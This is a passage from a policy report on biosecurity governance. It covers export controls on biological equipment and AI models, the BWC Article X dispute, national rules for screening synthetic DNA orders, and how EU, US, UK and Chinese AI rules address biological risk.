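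Resolution 1540 gave nearly every government a legal duty and a reason to pass laws, which the Australia Group, with 42 member countries, could not have done. The Group has done more to make national laws compatible, because its members agree on the length of DNA that triggers a licence and tell one another when they refuse one. The resolution's assistance programme is probably more useful than a longer control list to a country with no biological legislation. The Group is more useful for stopping a particular machine from reaching a particular buyer, provided the seller is in a member country.

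### Software, model weights and biological data

The Australia Group already controls one kind of biological software. The software must be designed for listed synthesisers and be able to design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. An AI model that only proposes protein sequences would not normally be covered, because it isn't designed to operate a synthesiser.

Even a broader entry would miss many biological AI tools because of the Australia Group's exemptions. Its software controls do not apply to software "in the public domain", meaning software available without restrictions on further distribution. Its technology controls also exempt publicly available information and basic scientific research. These exemptions protect ordinary science by letting biologists publish papers without a licence. But if the group listed biological design models and kept the exemptions,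 a developer that shared a model only with vetted users might need an export licence, while one that released it to everyone would not.

#### The withdrawn control on model weights

In January 2025, the United States introduced a control on the weights (trained parameters) of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and exempted published open-weight models. In May 2025, before most companies had to comply, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the government formally withdrew the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

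The rule was a poor fit for biological risk anyway. Evo 2, the genome model behind the AI-designed bacteriophages, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fiftieth of the threshold. The exemption for open-weight models would have covered it even above the threshold. A threshold based on computing power misses small specialised models, which may be more capable in biology than the large general-purpose models it covers.

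The new US rule controls hardware instead. Among other things, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they have reason to know that it provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Chips, like synthesisers, are physical goods that a control list can describe by their performance. Controls on chips may slow the training of large models, but they cannot recall a model already published.

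The EU has also extended its controls on chips, by a route that could matter for biology. Its export list normally follows the decisions of international clubs, which work by consensus. After reports that Russia had blocked new controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the club for conventional arms and related technology, EU governments committed to controls outside it and added them to EU law in 2025. They added more in 2026. Countries that agree can therefore coordinate even when a club is deadlocked, but fewer countries then share the list.

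#### Data and laboratory equipment

The Australia Group's control lists have no separate entry for biological datasets, but the United States has acted alone to control some of the equipment that produces them. In January 2025 it introduced controls on certain laboratory instruments, citing their relevance to "militarily relevant technologies", according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The instruments include advanced machines for analysing cells and proteins, and the government was concerned that their data could help train biological AI tools. A separate Justice Department rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts access by China and five other countries to large sets of Americans' genetic data, but does not cover data on pathogens.

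These measures depart from earlier American practice. In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had introduced controls on 37 emerging technologies since 2018, all but one through multilateral groups. Acting alone is quicker, but buyers may be able to get similar instruments from another country. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026) describes a US Treasury proposal to restrict investment in some foreign biotechnology, including certain bioinformatics tools. The proposal is part of the wider American restrictions on Chinese biotechnology, but it would not control exports.

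Control lists work well for machines and for software sold to known customers. They could probably extend to closed design tools, since the developer can check who is using them. They can do little about open-weight models unless countries end the exemption for published material, which no member of the Australia Group appears to have proposed. The group discussed the benefits and risks of AI at its June 2026 meeting but announced no controls on models.

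### The dispute over Article X

Export controls can make it harder for countries to buy technology for medicine or farming, and Article X of the BWC gives those countries a basis for complaint. Under that article, parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes, and they must avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development. Article III, however, forbids parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them. The treaty does not specify how a government should balance these obligations when a fermenter could make either a vaccine or a weapon.

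Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have led importing states' opposition to export controls. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of the parties' views, reports their argument that sanctions and other restrictions violate Article X by keeping out supplies needed for health and science. Some importing states also regard the Australia Group as discriminatory, because its members decide among themselves which goods to control and apply the controls mainly to non-members. During the protocol talks of the 1990s, some wanted to abolish all restrictions on trade between BWC parties, while others wanted an international body to rule on disputed export refusals.

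Exporting states reply that they do not restrict legitimate transfers and already provide a great deal of cooperation. They also claim a sovereign right to decide whether a sale might contribute to a weapon, since Article III of the BWC makes each of them responsible for what it transfers. If a government had to explain a refusal to an international body, it might have to reveal secret intelligence about the buyer. BWC membership also proves little about a buyer's intentions, since the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while it was a member.

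The exporting states have the better argument about who should decide, because a state must be able to refuse suspicious sales to keep its promise under Article III. But the importing states have a stronger case on accountability, since the government that refuses a licence also judges whether the refusal was fair, and the buyer may never learn the real reason.

There is very little evidence to narrow the disagreement. No public source appears to record how many licences governments refuse for biological goods, for which destinations, or on what grounds. Australia Group members share their refusals with one another in confidence. Even a full count of refusals would miss cases where a bank or supplier avoids a customer in a sanctioned country and no one applies for a licence.

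The amount of cooperation also doesn't show whether a government's export refusals are fair, since it can fund many health projects and still refuse some sales unfairly. Since 2011, the parties have encouraged one another to report every two years on how they carry out Article X. *BWC Article X* found only 39 reports from 12 states and the EU, excluding those from an international partnership. Exporting states could publish yearly totals of refusals by type of equipment and broad reason without exposing intelligence. These totals would at least show whether refusals are common.

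#### The August 2026 talks

At the BWC talks in August 2026, delegations agreed to recall what earlier review conferences had said about restrictions on transfers, and that parties should avoid hampering one another's development. They disagreed over whether national transfer rules should be consistent with "the Convention" or with the Convention "including inter alia Article X".

According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the United States argued that naming Article X without the other articles would unbalance the text. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed. Iran, Cuba, China and Belarus wanted to keep the reference because the passage was about cooperation under Article X. India, which was helping to broker the text, said everyone in the small drafting group had been able to accept it. South Korea was willing to consider the reference but opposed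 a separate mention of export-control systems.

The United States then offered to accept Article X if the text also encouraged assistance in carrying out the whole convention, including Article III. Cuba said this would open "a Pandora's box", and China saw no direct link between the two articles. Iran responded with a paragraph, which it said came from the 2011 review conference, discouraging states from using Article III to restrict peaceful transfers. None of these proposals would oblige a government to grant a licence, but each side wanted wording it could cite when someone next challenged a refusal.

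After talks between the two sides, India proposed what it called a "delicate compromise" on a new advisory group for cooperation. The delegations still could not agree whether the group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation under Article X. The United States and Germany preferred "may", while Iran wanted "will". The question remains open for the final session in December.

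## How far have countries agreed on screening orders for synthetic DNA?

Governments and companies largely agree on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but much less on whether to make screening compulsory. No major economy appears to require it of every supplier yet. Export licences control where DNA synthesisers go, but not what a supplier makes for customers in its own country, so screening is the main safeguard for those orders.

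### What happens to an order

When a laboratory orders a gene, the supplier first compares it with known hazards. A match does not prove that the order is dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives. A staff member who knows the biology therefore reviews the match and can ask the customer what the gene is for.

The supplier also needs to know who will end up with the DNA, since the buyer may be a purchasing department or a reseller. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR in the US health department, describes guidance under which suppliers should verify the legitimacy of everyone who receives a sequence of concern, including the end user. Everyone in the chain should also keep a record of the transfer.

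If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it. Investigators can use records of orders, even those that seemed fine at the time, to trace DNA after an incident. Suppliers can use them to check whether several small pieces from a customer's earlier orders belong together.

Even careful suppliers can treat the same order differently. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that companies compile their lists of hazardous sequences independently, so a customer could try several suppliers, hoping that one would not flag the order. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that suppliers also differ over the shortest sequence they check and when they pass an order to a human reviewer.

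### From resemblance to function

The oldest test for whether a sequence is of concern is whether it resembles part of a listed pathogen. The United States began to move away from this test with a framework it released in April 2024. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would compare pieces of at least 200 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA) with government lists of dangerous agents. From 13 October 2026, the minimum would fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would also look for sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even if they came from an unlisted organism.

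The two tests can produce opposite results. Most of a listed bacterium's thousands of genes do ordinary work that any cell needs. A strict resemblance test may flag one of these genes but miss a toxin gene from an unlisted species, while a function test would flag the toxin gene and pass the ordinary one. A function test also suits sequences redesigned with AI, which may look unfamiliar but keep a harmful function. Gammack, whose company would have to apply the new test, agrees that comparison with known pathogens becomes less reliable as AI improves.

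However, biologists do not know what many genes do, and a short piece of DNA gives little evidence of its function. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so a piece of 50 nucleotides can specify at most 16 amino acids, while a typical protein has several hundred. Software often has to infer function from similarity to a gene that someone has already studied, so a function test still depends partly on resemblance, though to a better-chosen set of sequences.

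Suppliers also had very little help preparing for the change. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that on 2 October 2026, eleven days before the function standard was due, the government had still not issued the guidance meant to make it workable. The White House then replaced the whole framework on 5 November.

### Why part of the list is secret

Governments publish the names of the pathogens they regulate, but a screening system needs more detail, including which parts of a genome matter and sometimes why. A complete list of these details would show an attacker which sequences to focus on, so those who maintain the most sensitive entries have good reason to restrict access.

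But keeping a screening list secret causes problems. Outside scientists can't correct an entry they can't see, and a customer may never learn why a harmless order was delayed. Secrecy also makes international agreement harder, because a government has to decide whether to trust a foreign list it can't fully inspect. Cryptography can partly help. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, runs a system that compares an encrypted order with an encrypted list, so neither side has to reveal its data. A government using such a system would still have to trust whoever chose the entries.

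IFP also advises against publishing lists of the suppliers that screen. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a similar goal for 2030, which they call "strategic ambiguity". By contrast, California's public universities must by state law buy from suppliers that meet the industry consortium's criteria or an equivalent, and they created a dashboard of suppliers that do, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

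The new federal policy also conflicts with IFP's advice, since researchers who may buy only from certified suppliers need to know which suppliers are certified. The conflict would largely disappear if every supplier had to screen, because a list of certified suppliers would then include every lawful supplier.

### The American policy of November 2026

NSTM-6 replaced the 2024 framework. President Trump had ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they finished 15 months late. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned that the order had left the framework's status uncertain.

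NSTM-6 is the funding condition described earlier, under which recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified companies, or "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI, a supplier qualifies by doing four things:

- running orders of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener, meaning a screening system, that NIST has verified
- verifying its customers
- reporting flagged orders
- keeping records for at least eight years

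The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The final stage would therefore take effect around 11 October 2027.

The largest change is to NIST's role. NIST will test screeners and suppliers, including through realistic attempts to evade screening. It will also write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Because screeners report directly, a supplier can't quietly overlook a profitable customer, but the FBI could receive many reports about harmless research unless NIST defines a flagged order carefully.

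The rule for benchtop synthesisers is also stricter. The 2024 framework covered their sale, whereas NSTM-6 requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This restores some of the control lost when a laboratory makes its own DNA instead of ordering it.

A university that falsely claimed to comply could face legal action as well as lose funding, because compliance affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities will probably respond by taking over purchases that individual laboratories used to make.

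#### What the policy leaves out

About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework*. This figure understates the gap in the policy's coverage, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for doing this.

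Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy and hopes it will lead suppliers to screen every customer, but he objects to the 50-nucleotide minimum because someone could order shorter pieces from several companies. A lower minimum would require suppliers to screen many more routine orders, and each supplier would still not see what the others had shipped. Fully solving that problem would require suppliers to share records.

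Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the benchtop rule applies to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. She also worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when scientists have many other ways to alter an organism. IFP believes almost every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA. Many of the methods Gronvall has in mind still use some synthetic DNA, and she considers screening necessary, so the two views are closer than they seem. She wants screening balanced with more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

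The most immediate doubt is whether NIST can carry out its duties under the policy, which are "subject to the availability of funding". 王 quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University saying that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without knowing whether the money will come. If NIST verified only a few screeners before October 2027, suppliers would have little choice of system, and the approved companies could raise their prices.

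### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can extend the rules to privately funded buyers nationwide. On 29 January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene-synthesis suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also set up a NIST programme to test biosecurity tools and require a review of which federal agencies have authority over biosecurity.

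According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), the House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a House bill, apparently this one, as narrower than the Senate's and sponsored by August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat. In mid-November, NTI was urging Congress to combine the two bills. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

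NTI wants the combined bill to cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, including their sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules and would review them every two years, compared with at least every four years for NSTM-6. The shorter interval seems sensible because AI-designed sequences became a practical concern for screening companies only recently.

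Support for a screening law is unusually broad. Life scientists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter, published on 3 June 2026, calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed, as did the Nobel laureate and protein designer David Baker. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories asked Congress to act in the current session.

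The AI executives were asking for a rule that another industry would pay for, so their support is weaker evidence that screening is worth the expense than support from the companies that would have to pay. But major American DNA companies, which already bear much of the expense, have also endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market.

States could act sooner than Congress. Hopkins lists bills in California and New York, and California's AB 1864 would set supplier requirements similar to those in the Senate bill. A company that sells nationwide might then apply one state's rule everywhere, but if several states passed different laws, the United States would have the same problem among its states that exists between countries.

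### What other countries require

The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 for both suppliers and users. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, its recommendations include an identity check on every order and proof of authorisation where a customer needs it. The guidance closely resembles what the US health department recommended in 2023. It was still voluntary in mid-2026, and the UK has nothing comparable to the American threat to withdraw research funding.

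The European Commission, the EU's executive, went further in December 2025 when it proposed a Biotech Act. The Act would apply to all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU. They would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Hopkins expects adoption in 2027, and the European Parliament and national governments can change the text before then. Each country would enforce the Act itself, so suppliers could still face closer inspection in some countries than in others.

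New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require suppliers to obtain approval and would make non-compliance an offence. The bill has stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms rather than over screening. Putting screening into a larger bill may save parliamentary time, but it makes a fairly uncontroversial measure depend on a contested one.

China and India have no national screening policy. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, provides for a list of controlled equipment and biological agents whose buyers must register, but that differs from setting rules for how DNA suppliers check sequences. Hopkins attributes the international pattern to market size and informal contacts between officials, which would explain why a small country like New Zealand acted while China and India did not. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with so few countries.

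Some governments regulate synthetic DNA without requiring suppliers to screen orders for it. France added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled microorganisms and toxins but has not told suppliers how to check orders. Singapore's export law covers synthetic DNA, but its domestic law on biological agents lists only natural pathogens, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A supplier in Singapore could therefore need a licence to export a sequence but face no equivalent rule when selling it within the country.

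| | United States (NSTM-6) | United Kingdom | European Union (proposed) | New Zealand (proposed) | China and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Executive policy tied to funding | Voluntary guidance | Binding law, if adopted | Binding law, if passed | No dedicated screening rule |
| Who is bound | Buyers with federal life-science funding; suppliers that want their business | Nobody | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Suppliers | Nobody |
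| Minimum length | 50 nucleotides | Apparently 50 nucleotides | Not settled | Left to later regulations | None |
| Customer checks | Required | Identity check on every order recommended | Required | Left to later regulations | None required |
| Benchtop machines | Must refuse jobs without a verified screener's approval | Included in the guidance | Must have built-in screening | Left to later regulations | No screening rule |
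| Reporting | Flagged orders go to federal authorities | Recommended for serious concerns | Suspicious transactions | Not settled | None required |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, action under the False Claims Act | None | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue | Criminal or regulatory offences | None |

### One order under four sets of rules

A small order illustrates the practical differences. Suppose a start-up with only private investors orders a piece of DNA 60 nucleotides long. Laboratories use such pieces every day, and the order is almost certainly harmless.

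In the United States, the piece is long enough to fall under NSTM-6, but the policy doesn't cover the buyer. A supplier that also serves federally funded laboratories may still run the order through its verified screener, since one system for all customers is simpler than two, but NTI notes that nothing requires this. Under the first stage of the 2024 framework, the piece would have been too short to require screening even if a federally funded laboratory had ordered it.

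A British supplier following the guidance would confirm the start-up's identity and, if the minimum is indeed 50 nucleotides, check the sequence. The guidance sets no penalty for a supplier that does neither.

In the European Union, whether the order is screened currently depends on the supplier and the member state. If the Biotech Act passes and its final text covers pieces this short, the supplier will have to screen the order regardless of who funds the buyer. A company with worldwide revenue of €100 million could be fined up to €5 million for ignoring the law.

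In China, the start-up might order from BGI or Tsingke Biotech, which belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and have said they follow its screening protocol. That protocol developed around orders for whole genes, so it may not cover a piece of 60 nucleotides. Another Chinese supplier might not screen the order at all.

The order is long enough to fall under the American policy and probably the British guidance, but neither requires the supplier to screen it. The proposed European law would come closest to closing this gap because it regulates the seller regardless of how the buyer is funded.

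### The standards that already cross borders

Suppliers agreed on a common screening protocol before governments did. In 2006, someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that did not check the buyer adequately, one of the episodes that Hopkins says exposed weak safeguards. Three years later, companies founded the consortium, whose protocol sets expectations for how close a match must be, when to escalate an order and what records to keep. Chinese companies are members, which is encouraging because it shows that firms in rival countries can accept the same procedure without their governments negotiating it.

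A protocol works only if companies apply it well, however. *Compounding asymmetries* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. This may be the study mentioned earlier, whose methods specialists disputed. Even so, 12 of the 13 consortium members shipped the fragments, as did 24 of the 25 other companies, so membership alone is not proof of effective screening.

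ISO 20688-2 is a more formal standard, which any country could write into law or purchasing contracts. The ISO 20688 series is divided by length. Part 1 covers the production and quality of pieces up to about 250 nucleotides, while Part 2 covers longer fragments, genes and genomes and contains the screening provisions. The start-up's order would therefore seem to fall under Part 1, which has no such provisions. A government that adopted the ISO standard unchanged would have a much higher minimum length for screening than the one in NSTM-6.

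The third effort comes from IBBIS, the Geneva organisation that maps DNA suppliers. It offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism, and resources for checking customers. *Closing the implementation gap* explains that suppliers can run the software themselves. This should appeal to companies that don't want to send customers' designs to a competitor or a foreign service. IBBIS developed the software with experts from four continents and based it in Switzerland so it would not appear to belong to any one country.

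IBBIS also leads the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which tries to bring national and commercial standards closer together. Participation is voluntary. Despite the free software, only 69 of the more than 700 suppliers that IBBIS knows of have so far adopted screening procedures that an outsider can identify. In interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported little or no screening by the companies they used, largely because few of the countries had clear rules on DNA synthesis. *Compounding asymmetries*, whose contributors include IBBIS and SecureDNA staff, concludes that many suppliers have never had to consider screening and are not opposed to it.

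### What mutual recognition would still require

Suppose the Biotech Act passes and a German supplier approved under it wants to sell to a federally funded American university. For the United States to accept that approval in place of its own, the two sides would need to settle several matters that their current texts leave open.

Countries would first need a shared test of screening systems. The test set has to include harmless sequences as well as dangerous ones, because a system that flagged everything would catch every threat but be useless to scientists. It should also stay confidential, or companies could tune their software to the test. NIST is developing its standards with EBRC, the American research consortium, which has consulted widely with industry. European officials would have more reason to trust the result if they helped design it. Customer checks also need a test, such as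 placing orders from invented buyers. Such tests will be harder to standardise because identity documents differ between countries.

A certificate would also need an expiry date. As the Hindustan Times article argues, software that passes today may fail a year later when new design methods appear, so someone has to pay for updates and check that suppliers install them.

The lists of sequences don't have to be identical, because a supplier serving both markets can screen against every entry on either list. If the American list had 1,000 entries and the European list 900, with 850 in common, the supplier would screen against 1,050. It would have some extra false alarms but no legal conflict. This works only if the supplier, or its screening software, has access to both lists. If NIST restricted its most sensitive entries to American companies, a German supplier could not show that it had screened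 for them. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is working on standard definitions that would at least let each side know what kinds of sequence the other includes.

Countries have made the least progress on cross-border reporting. NSTM-6 directs reports to American authorities, and the Biotech Act would create a European reporting system. Neither would automatically warn suppliers in other countries about a customer who has been refused. Companies may hesitate to share a customer's name because of privacy law, or because a wrongly accused customer could sue. Some specialists have proposed a "safe harbour" that would legally protect suppliers that share such information in good faith. Mistrust between the United States and China is a further obstacle. Hopkins argues that growing competition discourages the exchange of information on suspicious orders, and that the discovery of an illegal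 laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas increased American suspicion.

### Can the American market spread screening abroad?

Hopkins argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty. American buyers account for about 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and any foreign supplier that wanted to keep them would have to follow American rules. The supplier would probably use the same system for its other customers, so those rules could reach roughly half of all orders worldwide.

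That estimate assumes a law covering every American buyer, which does not yet exist. NSTM-6 affects a much smaller share. If American purchases were 35% of the world market and federally funded laboratories made half of them, the policy would directly cover 17.5% of the world market. The half is only an illustration, and the true share could be lower because drug companies and contract researchers are large buyers. Any effect beyond these orders depends on suppliers choosing to treat all their customers alike.

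For a supplier that already screens, qualifying may require little more than new software and paperwork, which is why the German company that IFP interviewed chose to upgrade. A small supplier with no American customers has nothing to gain from qualifying, and the weakest-supplier problem concerns such companies. If the United States restricts purchases from Chinese biotechnology companies on security grounds, it may also remove their commercial reason to meet American screening standards. ChinaTalk suggests that the two governments discuss screening directly, which would avoid this problem but require the diplomacy that Hopkins hopes to do without.

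The European Union could exert similar pressure once the Biotech Act is in force. A supplier selling to both markets would then face two sets of tests and audits and have a strong reason to lobby for mutual recognition. If both markets had compatible rules, a supplier that doesn't screen orders would have fewer customers than if only one market required screening.

#### The cost to suppliers

AEI cites a British analysis which found that screening produces about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and expects similar results in the United States. Most of the benefit must come from preventing attacks, so the figure depends on how likely and how harmful the analysts assumed those attacks would be. Screening would still be worth its cost if the benefits were only a third of what the analysts calculated, but nobody knows the probability of an attack well enough to rule out a larger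 overestimate.

Even if screening benefits society as a whole, its costs may fall unevenly. A large supplier can spread the cost of compliance staff over many orders, while a small one cannot, and established companies could welcome strict rules because they keep competitors out. AEI and Hopkins both take this risk of regulatory capture seriously. AEI argues that uniform standards and free screening tools reduce it. Hopkins recommends a competitive market of outside screening services so that small suppliers need not build their own systems. Nearly all such services are currently American, so this would also help American exports, and a foreign government might reasonably ask whether a screening requirement had become a way to sell American software.

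Screening also burdens customers. Esvelt expects the new policy to add a great deal of work for university biosafety officers, and even a short delay matters to a scientist who orders DNA every week. Strict rules could also backfire in poorer countries. *Compounding asymmetries* warns that if international standards start with advanced function-based screening, suppliers that have never screened may decide not to take part. It recommends that they begin with basic sequence and identity checks and add the harder ones over time. A buyer looking for weak screening would still find it during the transition, so suppliers would need a deadline for moving beyond the basic checks.

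India is one place where a cheaper approach could develop. The Hindustan Times article proposes that Indian companies offer affordable screening updates to laboratories at home and across the Global South, much as India has done with digital identity and payments. India has the technical workforce and a drug industry used to foreign inspections, but it lacks a rule of its own that would give Indian suppliers a reason to buy the service.

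## How do national AI rules and company policies deal with biological risk?

Rules for AI developers can stop a harmful project before anyone orders DNA. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China all treat biological weapons as a danger of advanced AI, but only the EU and three American states have laws that require developers to address it. Those laws largely leave each company to decide what level of biological ability in an AI model is too dangerous.

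### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply only to models with "systemic risk". A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those with systemic risk must still meet these.

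The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail and lists four risks that developers must always assess. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did, have to convince the Commission in some other way that they comply.

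Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under these powers yet.

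The EU's AI Office may struggle to judge whether a company's biological testing is good enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report from October 2026, finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they tell the office. Their methods, comparison groups and reporting formats differ, so officials can't easily compare two models. Most tests cover the version sold to the public, although some companies offer selected scientists a less restricted version. GovAI recommends that developers test these trusted-access versions as well, report uplift in a standard format, and state in advance what they will do when a model reaches each capability threshold.

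### American state laws

California's law on advanced AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow on 1 January 2027. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed one in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as substantially harmonised. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

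The laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model can meet this definition by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Harm from information that is already public doesn't count. This exclusion matters in biology because most dangerous facts have already been published. It would probably cover a chatbot that repeats a published paper, but it is less clear whether it covers one that works out why a user's experiment failed, since no publication contains that answer.

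State laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their risk thresholds, report on each new model before release, and tell the state about serious incidents, but developers set the thresholds themselves. A company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a check on compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework without judging whether the framework was strict enough.

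The three states' laws also include a kind of mutual recognition, which lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as substantially equivalent. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in these states, which includes effectively every major developer in the world. However, collecting a penalty from a foreign company with no American office could be difficult.

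### Federal testing and the September accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so the federal government relies mainly on agreements with companies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two presidential directives from June 2026 as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first placed few restrictions on AI companies. The executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order focuses on cybersecurity, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers.

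The government reportedly finished the detailed testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to release it. Until he does, outsiders can't check whether the government tests models for biological risk or what happens if a model does badly.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and received approval for a broad release in July. The think tank is a critic of the administration but accepts that the action against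 Mythos may have been legitimate. The two episodes show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law, but because they arose from worries about hacking, they give little evidence of how it would respond to a biological risk.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for dangers that include biosecurity and chemical threats. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not name a common auditor or test method, so two companies could pass audits that test different things. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

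### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no law on advanced AI models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities, including in biology and chemistry, when developers agree to give it access. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers safeguards and open-source models. The institute can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but it can't order the company to delay a release.

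The government has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, which reprints the official announcement, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing, model credits and support. The lab will work on ways to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It is a research organisation with no stated power over developers, and it would be an awkward regulator because it depends on two of them.

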